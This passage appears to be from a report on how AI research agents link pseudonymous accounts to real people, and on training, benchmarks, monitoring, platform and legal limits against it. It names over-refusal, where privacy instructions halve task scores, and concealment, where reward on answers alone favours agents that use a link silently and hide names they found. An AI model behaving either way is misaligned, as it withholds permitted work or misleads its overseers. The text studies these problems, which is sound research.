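If one user in 100 is dangerous, the search is justified only if the harm is less than 99 times the benefit. The benefit is only what the search adds to the best alternative. The police or a charity that traces missing people can look for the sister, ask whether she wants contact and tell the family that she is safe. This gives an honest brother most of what he needs and a stalker almost nothing. The agent's search might save the brother a few anxious days, but it could get a stalker's victim killed, so the harm is likely to be well over 99 times the benefit.

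An agent that can't tell whether a user's story is true can look for help that would be very useful to an honest user but of little use to a dishonest one. For example, it can help the user prove control over an account, file a police report or request the removal of a fake profile. If no such help exists and the subject is a private person, the agent should refuse, even though this will sometimes fail an honest user.

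### What developers have written down

Developers' published rules cover parts of this problem, mostly in general terms. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Incidental linking is one of those situations, since the user's instructions are about something else.

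Under the new Spec's five values, models should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. Minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. Both values can apply to the library's maintainer, who is affected without being a user. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already included preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals.

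With values this broad, the model has to work out for itself that it should be careful about combining a staff page with a forum post. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions in detail in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they teach little about difficult cases. A request for a stranger's home address has an obvious answer, but it is less clear whether an agent should look into the only maintainer of a library that a company will depend on.

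According to Mowshowitz, the highest-level rules, which neither users nor developers can override, now put more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. But Mowshowitz also says users can now explicitly override the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects, because it has moved to a lower level. An unrequested link is arguably a side effect of research. A user comparing software libraries is unlikely to have overridden this principle, so it would still apply by default.

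Controlling the side effect and communicating it could also conflict. Controlling it means not making the link, or at least not spreading it. Communicating it could mean telling the user about the link, which would reveal the maintainer's name. An agent can avoid revealing the name by saying that it came across personal information and left it out because the question didn't call for it. Even that tells a curious user that there is something to find, so it is better if the agent doesn't look in the first place.

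OpenAI has a more specific rule about individuals. It says in a document on its privacy safeguards that it trains its models to turn down some requests for private or sensitive details about people, "even if publicly available". OpenAI therefore doesn't treat public information as always free to use. But the rule as worded applies to requests, so a model could follow it and still volunteer the maintainer's name to the person comparing software libraries, who never asked for it.

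Safeguards built around the user have a similar limit. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes protections for the company's always-on personal agents, including rules that users can set and a separate check before an agent acts. OpenAI presents them as a way to protect the user's information and leave important decisions to the user, but a maintainer whose name turns up in somebody else's research can't set those rules. Meta's ban on using its AI services for surveillance also restricts what users may do, so it is a poor fit for a link the user never wanted.

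Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A model with sound judgment could recognise an unfair link that no rule mentions, which helps when the link comes from information as ordinary as a handle and a staff page. But outsiders would find it harder to say in advance what such a model should do in the case of the library's maintainer, and so harder to show that it had acted wrongly.

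None of these documents guarantees how a model will behave. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In an October 2026 test of surveillance requests, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) found that ChatGPT sometimes declined a request but explained in general terms how to carry it out.

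## Training agents not to make or reveal the link

A developer can write a rule against linking pseudonymous accounts to real people when the user hasn't asked for it, but an agent will follow the rule reliably only if its training rewards following it. Much of a research agent's training uses tasks that reward nearly the opposite.

### Practice at finding obscure people

BrowseComp, a widely used test for research agents, has 1,266 questions. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote them to be hard to answer but easy to check. Many describe their target only indirectly (*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, 2026). To give an invented example, an agent might have to name a footballer who was born in a port, had a father who repaired clocks and later ran a bakery. The agent would guess, search and drop candidates who don't fit, and it would identify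 the hospital worker who keeps bees in the same way.

Developers also train agents on puzzles like these. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that generate them automatically. One, WebSailor, collects connected facts about rare subjects and turns them into questions with vague dates and hidden names. Another, ASearcher, makes existing questions harder by adding facts and replacing specific terms with vague descriptions.

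The simplest scoring rule gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so an agent that is 20% sure of a name averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by abstaining. The score doesn't depend on whether the person wants to be found. Grading research reports can create a similar pressure to name people, because a grader that gives credit for relevant detail may give some for the name and employer of a software library's maintainer.

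There is direct evidence that rewarding only success can make an agent more likely to reveal private information. Gurung and colleagues trained a small model on questions that combined a company's internal documents with web pages. The share of tasks it solved rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but the share in which its web queries revealed company information also rose, from 34.0% to 51.8%. After training, the agent sent more queries, which gave an observer more information.

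Practice on puzzles may also make agents more likely to unmask people during ordinary tasks, but none of these studies tested this. The effect is plausible because the steps are the same. However, judging by BrowseComp's subjects, most of its answers are probably public figures, works or places, and an agent might learn to search this hard only when given a puzzle.

### Four kinds of training signal

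Refusal examples are the simplest way to teach restraint. Trainers pair a request, such as one for a stranger's home address, with the response they want, and train the model to make that response more likely. Examples that contain only requests and answers don't directly teach the model anything about searching. They also work poorly for incidental linking, because a question about a software library gives the agent no reason to refuse. A better example would be a complete run in which an agent judges the library by its release history and never looks into the maintainer.

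In a preference comparison, a judge receives two responses to the same task and picks the better one. Developers can use these choices to adjust the agent directly, or to train a reward model, which predicts the judge's choices and whose predictions serve as scores. If both reports leave out the maintainer's name, the judge must also see the searches to favour the agent that never looked for it.

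Developers can also give a grading model written principles, such as "report only links that the owner has stated openly", and have it score responses against them. One principle can cover thousands of situations that nobody has written an example for, but graders may apply it differently. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had four leading models judge whether responses leaked sensitive information. Agreement between pairs of judges averaged 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.71 when the judges could also read what people had said about other responses to the same task.

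In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task several times, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. A common method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the rewards for the whole group. Training makes an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. This can change the agent's searches and notes as well as its answer. But if the reward depends only on the answer, the searches will change in whatever way improves the answer's score.

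The table shows which of the four places where a link can do harm each signal can reach.

| Signal | What it scores | Queries | Reasoning | Answer | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples | Similarity to the example | Only if the examples are full runs | Only if the examples are full runs | Yes | Only if the examples include stored notes |
| Preference comparisons | Which response a judge prefers | If the judge sees them | If the judge sees it | Yes | If the judge sees the notes |
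| Written principles | Compliance, as a grader sees it | If the grader sees them | If the grader sees it | Yes | If the grader sees the notes |
| Reinforcement learning on whole trajectories | Whatever the reward counts | If the reward counts them | Only what the model writes down | Yes | If the reward counts the notes |

Developers often combine these methods, for instance by using a written principle to set the reward in reinforcement learning. An agent's use of memory is the hardest behavior to train, because a stored link may do harm only in a later conversation, after the scored attempt has ended.

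### Tests of what agents give away

Most privacy benchmarks for agents measure whether an agent passes on secrets from its user's own files. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 493 such cases. In one, an agent must write to its user's manager after reading the user's calendar, which shows a lunch with a recruiter. The earlier steps are fixed in advance, so the model writes, and is scored on, only the final message. OpenAI's GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 25.68% of cases even when instructed to protect privacy, although it did well when asked whether sharing such information was acceptable.

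*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of a shopping site, a forum and a code-hosting site. In each of 246 tasks, the user supplied a text that mixed relevant facts with sensitive ones the task didn't require. A grading model checked every action, so typing a sensitive fact into a search box counted as a leak even if the final post left it out. At first, agents leaked sensitive facts in 12% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model. Instructing them to reason about privacy reduced this considerably and hardly affected their performance.

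A single run of a fixed test can underestimate how much an agent leaks. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that turning fixed benchmarks into live environments revealed substantially more leakage. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a study in which GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40. The rate reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model leaked different facts each time.

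These benchmarks do cover some third parties, because a user's emails contain other people's secrets. Tamber and colleagues deliberately balanced their scenarios among secrets about the user, about somebody else and about several people. But the secret is already in the user's files, and the agent only has to avoid revealing it. An agent that unmasks a library's maintainer creates a link that wasn't in anyone's files.

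*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* tests links that an agent has to make itself. The researchers created pairs of ten-record tables. One table in each pair was anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. In the ordinary version of the task, the user asked a harmless question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 77% of 60 cases, compared with 40% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 13% for GPT-5.

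Of these benchmarks, this one comes closest to measuring incidental linking, but it is still far from web research. The agents received both tables, so they didn't have to search for anyone. Each task also required both tables, which made comparing rows more reasonable than investigating a software maintainer would be. The percentages therefore show that models can make unrequested links, but not how often a web agent would.

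### What training has achieved

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to consider whether each fact suits the setting before sharing it. A dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), describes the method in detail. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, 590 of them for training, and labelled some facts in each as required and others as restricted. The model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer, which earned this reward:

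R = (required items in the answer / all required items) − (restricted items in the answer / all restricted items)

An answer with all four required items and one of two restricted items would earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A response in the wrong format earned −1. A program checked only the answer for keywords, so the reasoning could include every restricted item without penalty.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of answers that included all the required information and none of the restricted information rose from 29.7% to 48.4%. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, which has longer material and more tool use. There, the share of the model's helpful answers that leaked private information fell from 52.4% to 45.7% with instructions to reason about privacy, and to 33.9% after training. Its average helpfulness stayed at about 2 out of 3.

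A keyword list misses paraphrases, and whoever writes it must know the secrets in advance. Tamber and colleagues used people's judgments instead. For 1,350 invented scenarios, 599 annotators compared two responses, marked what each had leaked or left out, and explained their choice. During training, a grading model used the annotators' comments as a guide when comparing new responses for the same scenario. The table shows the results for one small model on 200 test scenarios.

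| Training | Leaked something | Left out something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Keyword reward from Lan and colleagues | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Reward model trained on the annotations | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Grader guided by the annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The last two methods reduced leaks by about the same amount, but training with the reward model did so partly by making the agent leave out more information. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, avoided both faults in 63.2% of scenarios without this training, far above the best of these results.

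Gurung and colleagues' work is more relevant to web agents because it scores search queries. They measured leakage with an adversary, a language model that saw only the agent's web queries and tried to work out private facts about the company. Running this adversary throughout training would have cost too much, so they trained a small model to estimate the probability P that a set of queries gives something away. Each new batch of queries then incurred the larger of two costs:

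direct cost = max(0, P(new batch) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(recent queries with the new batch) − max(P(recent queries without it), 0.5))

Suppose P is 0.3 for the new batch, 0.4 for the earlier queries and 0.8 for all of them together. The direct cost is zero and the mosaic cost is 0.3, so, in line with the aggregation argument, the agent receives a penalty of 0.3 for queries that look harmless by themselves.

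Training with this penalty added to the rewards for success raised the share of tasks the agent solved from 48.7% to 58.1% and cut the share in which it leaked from 34.0% to 6.5%. Instructing the untrained agent to protect privacy reduced leakage only to 25.5%. On a sample of 100 tasks, a judge not used in training found more leakage overall but a similar fall, from 52.0% to 14.3%.

The trained agent sent more web queries than before, 5.1 per task instead of 3.8, but only 16.8% of them named the company, down from 42.9%. It had learned to find what it needed while revealing less about its purpose. This is useful for protecting the secrets of the company using the agent. But if developers penalised queries that pair a handle with a real name, the agent might search for each separately, which would reveal less to the search provider but still unmask the maintainer.

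None of these training studies tested whether the gains extend to strangers an agent finds on the open web. Gurung and colleagues' agent learned to protect its user's information while searching a fixed collection of web pages. Their results are good evidence that training can change how an agent searches, but much weaker evidence that it can teach an agent which people not to search for.

### The price of a link

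Developers who want to discourage unwarranted links through rewards have to make the penalty large enough. Suppose that naming the library's maintainer adds 0.1 to a report's score because the report looks more thorough, and that a grader detects an unwarranted link 30% of the time. If each detected link costs p points, naming the maintainer changes the average score by:

0.1 − 0.3 × p

This is negative only if p is greater than 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. With a penalty of 0.2, the agent still gains 0.04 on average, so training would teach it to keep naming people. The penalty has to rise in proportion to what the name adds. In a report about a suspicious seller, a name might add 0.3, so the penalty would have to exceed 1.

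False alarms also raise the minimum penalty. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of reports that contain no unwarranted link, an agent that names nobody loses 0.05p on average. Naming the maintainer is then the worse choice only if p is greater than 0.1 / (0.3 − 0.05), or 0.4. If the grader wrongly flags 25% of these reports, p has to exceed 2. With a penalty that large, an agent could learn to avoid any task that involves a person, so improving the grader helps more than raising the penalty.

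### How grading the answer could teach concealment

If the grader reads only the finished report, an agent can also avoid the penalty by making the link and leaving it out of the report. For example, it could still advise against using the library because of the maintainer's divorce, without giving that reason.

| What the agent does | Added to the score | Chance of detection | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
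| Doesn't look into the maintainer | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Makes the link and names the maintainer | 0.10 | 30% | −0.05 |
| Makes the link and uses it without the name | 0.06 | 2% | +0.05 |

Training would favour the third behaviour even if the agent had no intention to deceive. The formula for comparing attempts makes this worse when every attempt in a group makes the link. Suppose two of four attempts name the maintainer and the grader catches both, so they earn 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The other two use the link quietly and earn 0.06. The formula gives −1 to the first two and +1 to the others, so training reinforces the quiet use of the link. It can't reinforce avoiding the link, because no attempt in the group avoided it.

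This is a prediction about training, but *AgentDoxx* found a similar gap when agents were only instructed not to identify anyone. It tested whether 12 model configurations could identify the people behind 143 synthetic interviews, with and without that instruction. The average share of people correctly named fell from 75.1% to 21.6% with the instruction. But in 37% of the runs that withheld a name, the right name had already appeared in the search results. And 58% of those runs still described the person in detail, for example by occupation and institution.

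A name can appear in search results without the agent having suspected anyone, so the 37% includes some runs in which the agent may never have made the link. In other runs the agent clearly had, such as one where it sent two queries containing the person's real name, received eight pages that mentioned it, and then returned an empty list of candidates. Two configurations, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, never gave the right name under the instruction, but the name appeared in their search results for 62% and 18% of interviews, respectively. A grader that read only the answers would have given both a perfect score.

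Developers can make concealment less rewarding by also scoring the agent's queries, the pages it opens and the notes it stores. Penalising its written reasoning is riskier, because the model might learn to leave out suspected names while still acting on them, and developers would lose one of their best ways to notice a link. They could instead keep the reasoning out of the reward and read it only to check the results of training.

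### Dividing the work into harmless steps

Lermen and colleagues doubt that model providers can block deliberate deanonymization, because their pipeline consists of "seemingly benign summarization, search and ranking tasks". A request to summarise a stranger's posts can look the same whether the summary is for a study of online forums or for matching the stranger with staff pages. Comparing embeddings is simple arithmetic, so that stage involves no model that could refuse. Lermen and colleagues still think that training models to refuse deanonymization requests "might also provide some benefit".

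Their doubts are well founded when someone sets out to unmask a person and controls what each model sees, but they apply much less to incidental linking. An agent assessing a software library chooses every search itself, with access to the user's question and all its earlier results. Because nobody has hidden the purpose of the work from it, the agent has the information it needs to recognise that the maintainer's home town has nothing to do with the release history.

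But some systems divide the work without bad intent. AutoProfiler, for example, splits profiling among four agents. If a research product is built similarly, one of its agents might be told only to find out where a certain person works. The agent that assigns the tasks then has to apply the rule, because it is the only one that receives the user's request.

An agent with memory can also split a task over time. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) studies the privacy risks of combining facts from separate sessions. A user might mention a friend's gaming handle in March and the same friend's new job in June, and an agent that remembers both could link them. Training on single conversations would never penalise this, because neither conversation contains the link.

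Training also restrains only the models that receive it. In *AgentDoxx*, two models that anyone can download and run were among the five most accurate at identifying people. Developers can prevent many accidental identifications by training their own products not to link accounts to real people or reveal the link, but a determined person can use a different model.

### Refusing too much

An agent can avoid every link by refusing tasks, so *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* also scored how well agents did their tasks, from 0 to 1. The table shows the effect of adding a privacy instruction, for ordinary tasks and for requests to find a specific person in the anonymous records.

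| Model | Cases with a link, ordinary task | Task score, ordinary task | Cases with a link, specific person | Task score, specific person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

On ordinary tasks, the instruction prevented most links and lowered the score by 0.05 to 0.10. When the user asked for a specific person, Claude 4.5's score fell by more than half, which the researchers regard as excessive refusal. But some people might want an agent to refuse in some of these cases, such as one in which a company suspected a customer of posting anonymous reviews and wanted to find that customer's record.

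*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems that serve several users, also shows that stricter privacy settings can reduce task completion. Moving from no privacy setting to the strictest one cut a single-agent system's violations from 10.3% to 2.1% of cases, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 86.1% to 74.1%. The study that Schneier on Security quotes found that models with privacy instructions tend to share everything or nothing, instead of judging each fact in its context.

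Researchers use several measures to distinguish good judgment from excessive caution. Shao and colleagues also report leaks as a share of helpful answers only, so a model can't improve that figure by refusing. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* records separately whether the agent refused, whether it completed the task, how helpful it was and whether the task required the disclosure. Tamber and colleagues count the answers that left out something needed.

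Tamber and colleagues also penalized very short responses during training. An agent lost up to 4 points if its response was less than half as long as the average of the two responses that the annotators had compared. If those averaged 200 words, a 50-word response would lose 2 points. The penalty stops an agent from avoiding leaks by saying almost nothing, but it doesn't apply to a long response that leaves out the important facts.

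Omissions are also harder to judge than leaks. On the same scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, agreement among Tamber and colleagues' annotators was 0.56 for leaks and only 0.12 for omissions. The low figure is partly a statistical effect of how few omissions they marked. The annotators also hadn't seen the documents and memories the agent worked from, so they could hardly notice a missing fact unless the other response included it. Tamber and colleagues didn't train their reward model on the omission labels, because there were too few to give a reliable signal. That may be why agents trained with the reward model learned to leave out more.

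Researchers could use pairs of similar tasks to test whether an agent identifies people only when appropriate. In one task, the user asks whether a code library is well maintained, and the maintainer's name appears nowhere on the repository. The agent fails if it looks for the name. In the other, the user asks whom to credit for the library, and the maintainer's profile gives a full name. The agent fails if it refuses to give that name.

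Suppose agent A makes a link in 2% of tasks that don't warrant one and refuses 45% of tasks that do, while agent B makes a link in 6% of the former and refuses 5% of the latter. If both kinds of task are equally common, agent A makes 40 more needless refusals than agent B for every 4 unwarranted links it avoids, so it is the better choice only if an unwarranted link does more than ten times as much harm as a needless refusal. If users rarely have a good reason to ask for a name, and tasks that warrant a link are only a tenth as common as those that don't, agent A is better as long as an unwarranted link does more harm than a needless refusal.

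## Limits set by providers, platforms, users and law

Even a trained agent will sometimes link an account to a person when it shouldn't. Providers can catch some of these failures by monitoring their agents, and platforms can make posts harder to collect. Account owners can change what their accounts reveal. Courts and regulators can hold somebody responsible for the harm, although it isn't always clear who that should be.

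### Monitoring and testing by providers

A provider can see patterns that no single request reveals. One request to summarise a stranger's posts means little, but 5,000 such requests followed by comparisons with staff pages look like mass profiling. Lermen and colleagues suggest that providers monitor for deanonymization, but doubt this would work well because each step resembles ordinary use.

Mass profiling is rare, so most alarms from a monitor that looks for it would be false. Suppose 500 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts profile private people in bulk. A monitor that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 400 profilers and about 5,000 other customers, such as recruiters and researchers. The provider would need people to review the flagged accounts before closing any, and those reviewers would have to read customers' private requests.

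Monitoring user accounts does little to stop incidental linking, because each user may trigger only one link, without asking for it. The provider would have to check the agent's searches instead. In the *AgentDoxx* tests, when an agent put the right person's name in a query, it went on to identify that person correctly in over 99% of runs. A program that reviews each query before it is sent could therefore stop many links, late in the search but before the search provider learns of them. However, those agents were told to identify someone, whereas in ordinary work a name in a query often belongs to a person the user asked about.

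Providers can also limit an agent's tools. According to SecurityLab, the agent that wrote dossiers on volunteers could use commercial databases and services that search leaked data. A general assistant rarely needs these, so most users would lose little if providers removed its access to them. The agent could still find staff pages and old forum posts on the open web.

*AgentDoxx* tested three models whose weights anyone can download. Without web search, they still named 15% to 28% of the people behind 822 synthetic interviews, using only what they had learned in training. For two of these models, the paper also compared people whose names the model had put in a query before any result mentioned them with people whose names it had first found in search results. Without search, the models could identify about 80% of the first group, but only 25% or 18% of the second, depending on the model.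 Limits on search therefore mainly protect people whom a model can't identify from its training alone, a group that probably includes most owners of pseudonymous accounts.

A provider could similarly restrict memory by letting an agent store what its user says about other people but not links the agent inferred. It could also delete notes about third parties after a set time. These limits would hardly affect someone planning a birthday dinner, since the agent could still remember which guests aren't speaking to each other. But the rule wouldn't protect a friend whose pseudonym the user had typed into the chat.

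爱范儿 reports that the researchers behind the dossier study want AI companies to test for intrusive investigations of ordinary people before they release a model, as they do for cyberattacks. *AgentDoxx* makes a similar recommendation, and its results suggest what such a test should include:

- Different reasoning settings. GPT-5.6 Terra searched for the right person by name in 6.0% of interviews with reasoning turned off and in 33.9% at its highest setting.
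- The model's stated confidence. For six model configurations, precision was only 18% to 45% across all the names they proposed, but 89% to 97% for the names they gave with high confidence. A test that counted every guess would make these agents look much less dangerous than they are.
- Every new model. On 143 of the interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42.0% of the people and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95.1%. The older model was a small one, so the gap may overstate the progress, but a test result from 2025 would clearly be out of date.

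A provider would also need to test for incidental linking. The test material needs protection because it pairs clues with the correct names, which identifies the people behind the accounts. The *AgentDoxx* researchers have released neither their transcripts nor the answers, and are designing a service that would let others run the test under controlled access.

A test changes nothing unless the provider decides beforehand which result would delay a release or remove a tool.

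### Access limits on platforms

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how quickly programs can request user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. These measures work best against a pipeline, which needs a profile of every candidate. Under a limit of 1,000 profiles a day, collecting the 89,000 Hacker News profiles in their experiment would take 89 days. A web agent that needs 30 pages about one person would not reach that limit. The limit also would not affect a platform's own assistant, such as Muse on Facebook and Instagram.

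Bulk limits also obstruct research. Ederer and colleagues needed about seven million posts to show that many posters on an abusive economics forum were writing from universities. If the site's administrator alone had held those posts, outsiders could not have tested the claim, and users might never have learned that their usernames exposed their IP addresses. Archives are similarly useful when a platform closes or an official deletes an embarrassing statement.

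A platform can reduce this problem by giving researchers bulk access under an agreement not to identify anyone. But a platform that chooses its own researchers can turn away those who might embarrass it, so an independent body should choose who gets access.

Forums could also remove old posts from search by default while leaving them readable on the site. An agent would then have a harder time finding somebody who mentioned a home town in 2011, which protects people who have forgotten what they wrote. Archives could still keep copies, so the public record would not be erased.

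Deleting a post gives weaker protection than it appears to. *Profiling for Pennies* reviewed the policies of ten large platforms with built-in AI features and found that half explicitly use what people publish there to generate AI answers. It also describes cases in which AI search tools still showed profiles, including phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts. When the researchers reported these cases to the platforms, some never replied, two asked for details, and only one indicated that it intended to address the problem. A platform that offers deletion should therefore also remove the material from its own AI search, though it can't remove copies that others have made.

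Much of what agents find comes from universities, employers and clubs, which publish names for ordinary reasons such as announcing a scholarship. *Profiling for Pennies* proposes that these publishers remove hidden data from files and make their pages harder to link to other sources. For example, a school could announce a prize without the winner's photograph or home town. The study found that publishers are often unwilling to delete old pages, because each one still serves its purpose and seems harmless on its own.

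### Rewriting posts

People can limit what an agent finds by deleting accounts they no longer use and by using separate accounts for different topics. Someone who discusses an illness under one handle and beekeeping under another gives an agent fewer facts to combine. This works only if they start early and are consistent, and it doesn't affect what relatives post.

A language model can also rewrite a text to remove identifying facts rather than disguise its style. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested several methods on 53 of the real interviews that Anthropic had published. They chose interviews that an agent had already linked to a particular person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors, with evidence that experts could check.

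AURA, a method for anonymizing text, starts with a web-search model that lists the details most likely to identify the speaker. Another model tries to infer those details from the text and rewrites it, repeating this until it can't infer any more or reaches a limit. AURA then compares the rewrite with the original to see which phrases had to change. It produces several versions of the original with only those phrases replaced, and picks one that reveals little while keeping as much useful content as possible.

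The researchers measured how much useful detail survived by pairing facts about each speaker's background with facts about what the speaker said. A hypothetical pair is that the speaker teaches in a primary school and distrusts automated marking. A pair survives if a reader of the rewritten interview can still recover both facts. Three models then tried to identify the speakers.

| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Paired facts that survived |
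|---|---|---|
| Mask names, dates and other standard identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Rewrite once, with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Rewrite once, with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Rewrite repeatedly to hide eight fixed attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with extra attributes chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0%–76.1% |
| Replace words partly at random, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

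The ranges for identified speakers cover the three attacking models. Masking standard identifiers is common practice when organizations release text, but two of the attacking models still identified at least half of the 53 speakers, and the third identified 26. Detailed instructions protected speakers less than minimal ones, probably because they also specified what the model should preserve. AURA protected speakers much better and kept 96% to 98% of the facts about what they had said, so most of what it removed was information about who they were.

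Using a model to remove identifying details is more useful for interviews than for many forums, where readers need those details to reply. A model could change the hospital worker's post to "Home late and the garden needs attention", which keeps the tiredness but leaves out the bees. If a model removed the bees from a question on a beekeeping forum, other members couldn't answer it.

Even zero identifications out of 53 is compatible with a true rate above 5%, and a future agent may succeed where these failed. A pseudonymous account is also harder to protect than one interview, because a rewriting tool that checks each post separately can miss facts that identify the writer only in combination.

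*AgentDoxx* tested rewriting as a defense on 143 synthetic interviews. After a program masked the names, 85.3% of the speakers were still identified by at least one agent. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%, and for 44 of the interviews no agent found the right person. But some agents detected that the false details didn't fit and dismissed them as transcription errors.

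### Planting decoys

The dossier study also tried putting false details on the web rather than in the text. 爱范儿 reports that the researchers planted reversible falsehoods about one volunteer without attracting other people's attention. They thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the volunteer's birth year and home town on social media, and slightly altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn.

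The agent noted in its dossier that the person was deliberately engaging in mild obfuscation. The invented girlfriend was the only decoy that had any effect, and it only made the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking. For a dossier at the study's average cost of about $100, that would be about $5.

This single case shows that an agent can recognize decoys of this kind as false, so nobody should rely on them for safety, but it doesn't show how often decoys fail. This volunteer may have had many reliable records that contradicted the false ones, and someone with little information online might be easier to hide. Older or more numerous decoys might also work better, and the same agent might have failed to detect these decoys on another run.

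Decoys that work can harm other people. A false home town and birth year may fit a stranger, and an agent that rejects the right person may name that stranger instead. In *AgentDoxx*, agents sometimes had the right name in their search results but gave a different answer, and 81.6% of those answers named a specific wrong person. A decoy that fails harms the account holder, because it shows anyone who reads the dossier that the account holder has something to hide.

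### Court rulings in the United States

US law has protected obscurity mainly in cases about the government. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the source of the phrase "practical obscurity", the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a person's compiled criminal record from journalists. Many of the entries were already public records at courthouses and police stations around the country, but the Court found a separate privacy interest in the compilation. The ruling interpreted a law governing which records federal agencies must release, so it doesn't stop a private user from having an agent compile the same facts.

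A related idea, the mosaic theory, concerns the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. Courts that apply the theory consider the cumulative effect of the data police collect, according to Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their movements, as revealed by more than a week of phone location records.

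The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerned a credit union robbery in Virginia. Witnesses and cameras revealed little except that the robber seemed to be talking on a phone, so the police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google's records led them to a suspect.

The Supreme Court held, six to three, that obtaining this location data was a search. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the police had used only a few hours of data, compared with days or months in earlier cases. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Court left lower courts to decide whether this warrant was valid,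 according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

The *Chatrie* ruling should make it harder for the police to obtain private location records without a valid warrant, but it may do less for people who post in public. Anyone can read a forum post, so the owner of a pseudonymous account can't easily claim that any one post is private. The best Fourth Amendment argument against police who use an AI agent to combine 2,000 posts relies on the mosaic theory, which holds that gathering enough information can count as a search even if gathering each piece does not. Stevens & Lee suggest that *Chatrie* may end that theory in practice, presumably because courts don't need to add up weeks of data if a few hours are already protected.

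These rulings don't limit what a private company or a former partner may do with an agent. Paleka and colleagues warn that, without legal limits, AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies as well as public bodies. It covers information about anyone who can be identified by means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, judged partly by cost and available technology. Cheap agents therefore bring more pseudonymous posts under the GDPR. A company might argue that nobody was reasonably likely to name a writer if doing so took a week of expert work, but that argument is much weaker when a search costs a few dollars.

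In the GDPR, "pseudonymisation" means processing data so that nobody can attribute them to a particular person without extra information, which the organization keeps separately. This is narrower than writing under a handle. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that such data aren't automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. They are personal data for a recipient that could reasonably identify the people, and a recipient with a capable web agent will find it harder to deny that it could.

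The GDPR exempts people who use data for purely personal or household purposes, so somebody who privately looks up a neighbour may have no duties under it. The exemption doesn't cover publishing the result on an open website, as the EU Court of Justice held in 2003 under the earlier directive. It also doesn't cover companies that supply the tools for personal use, or a business that asks an agent about a software library.

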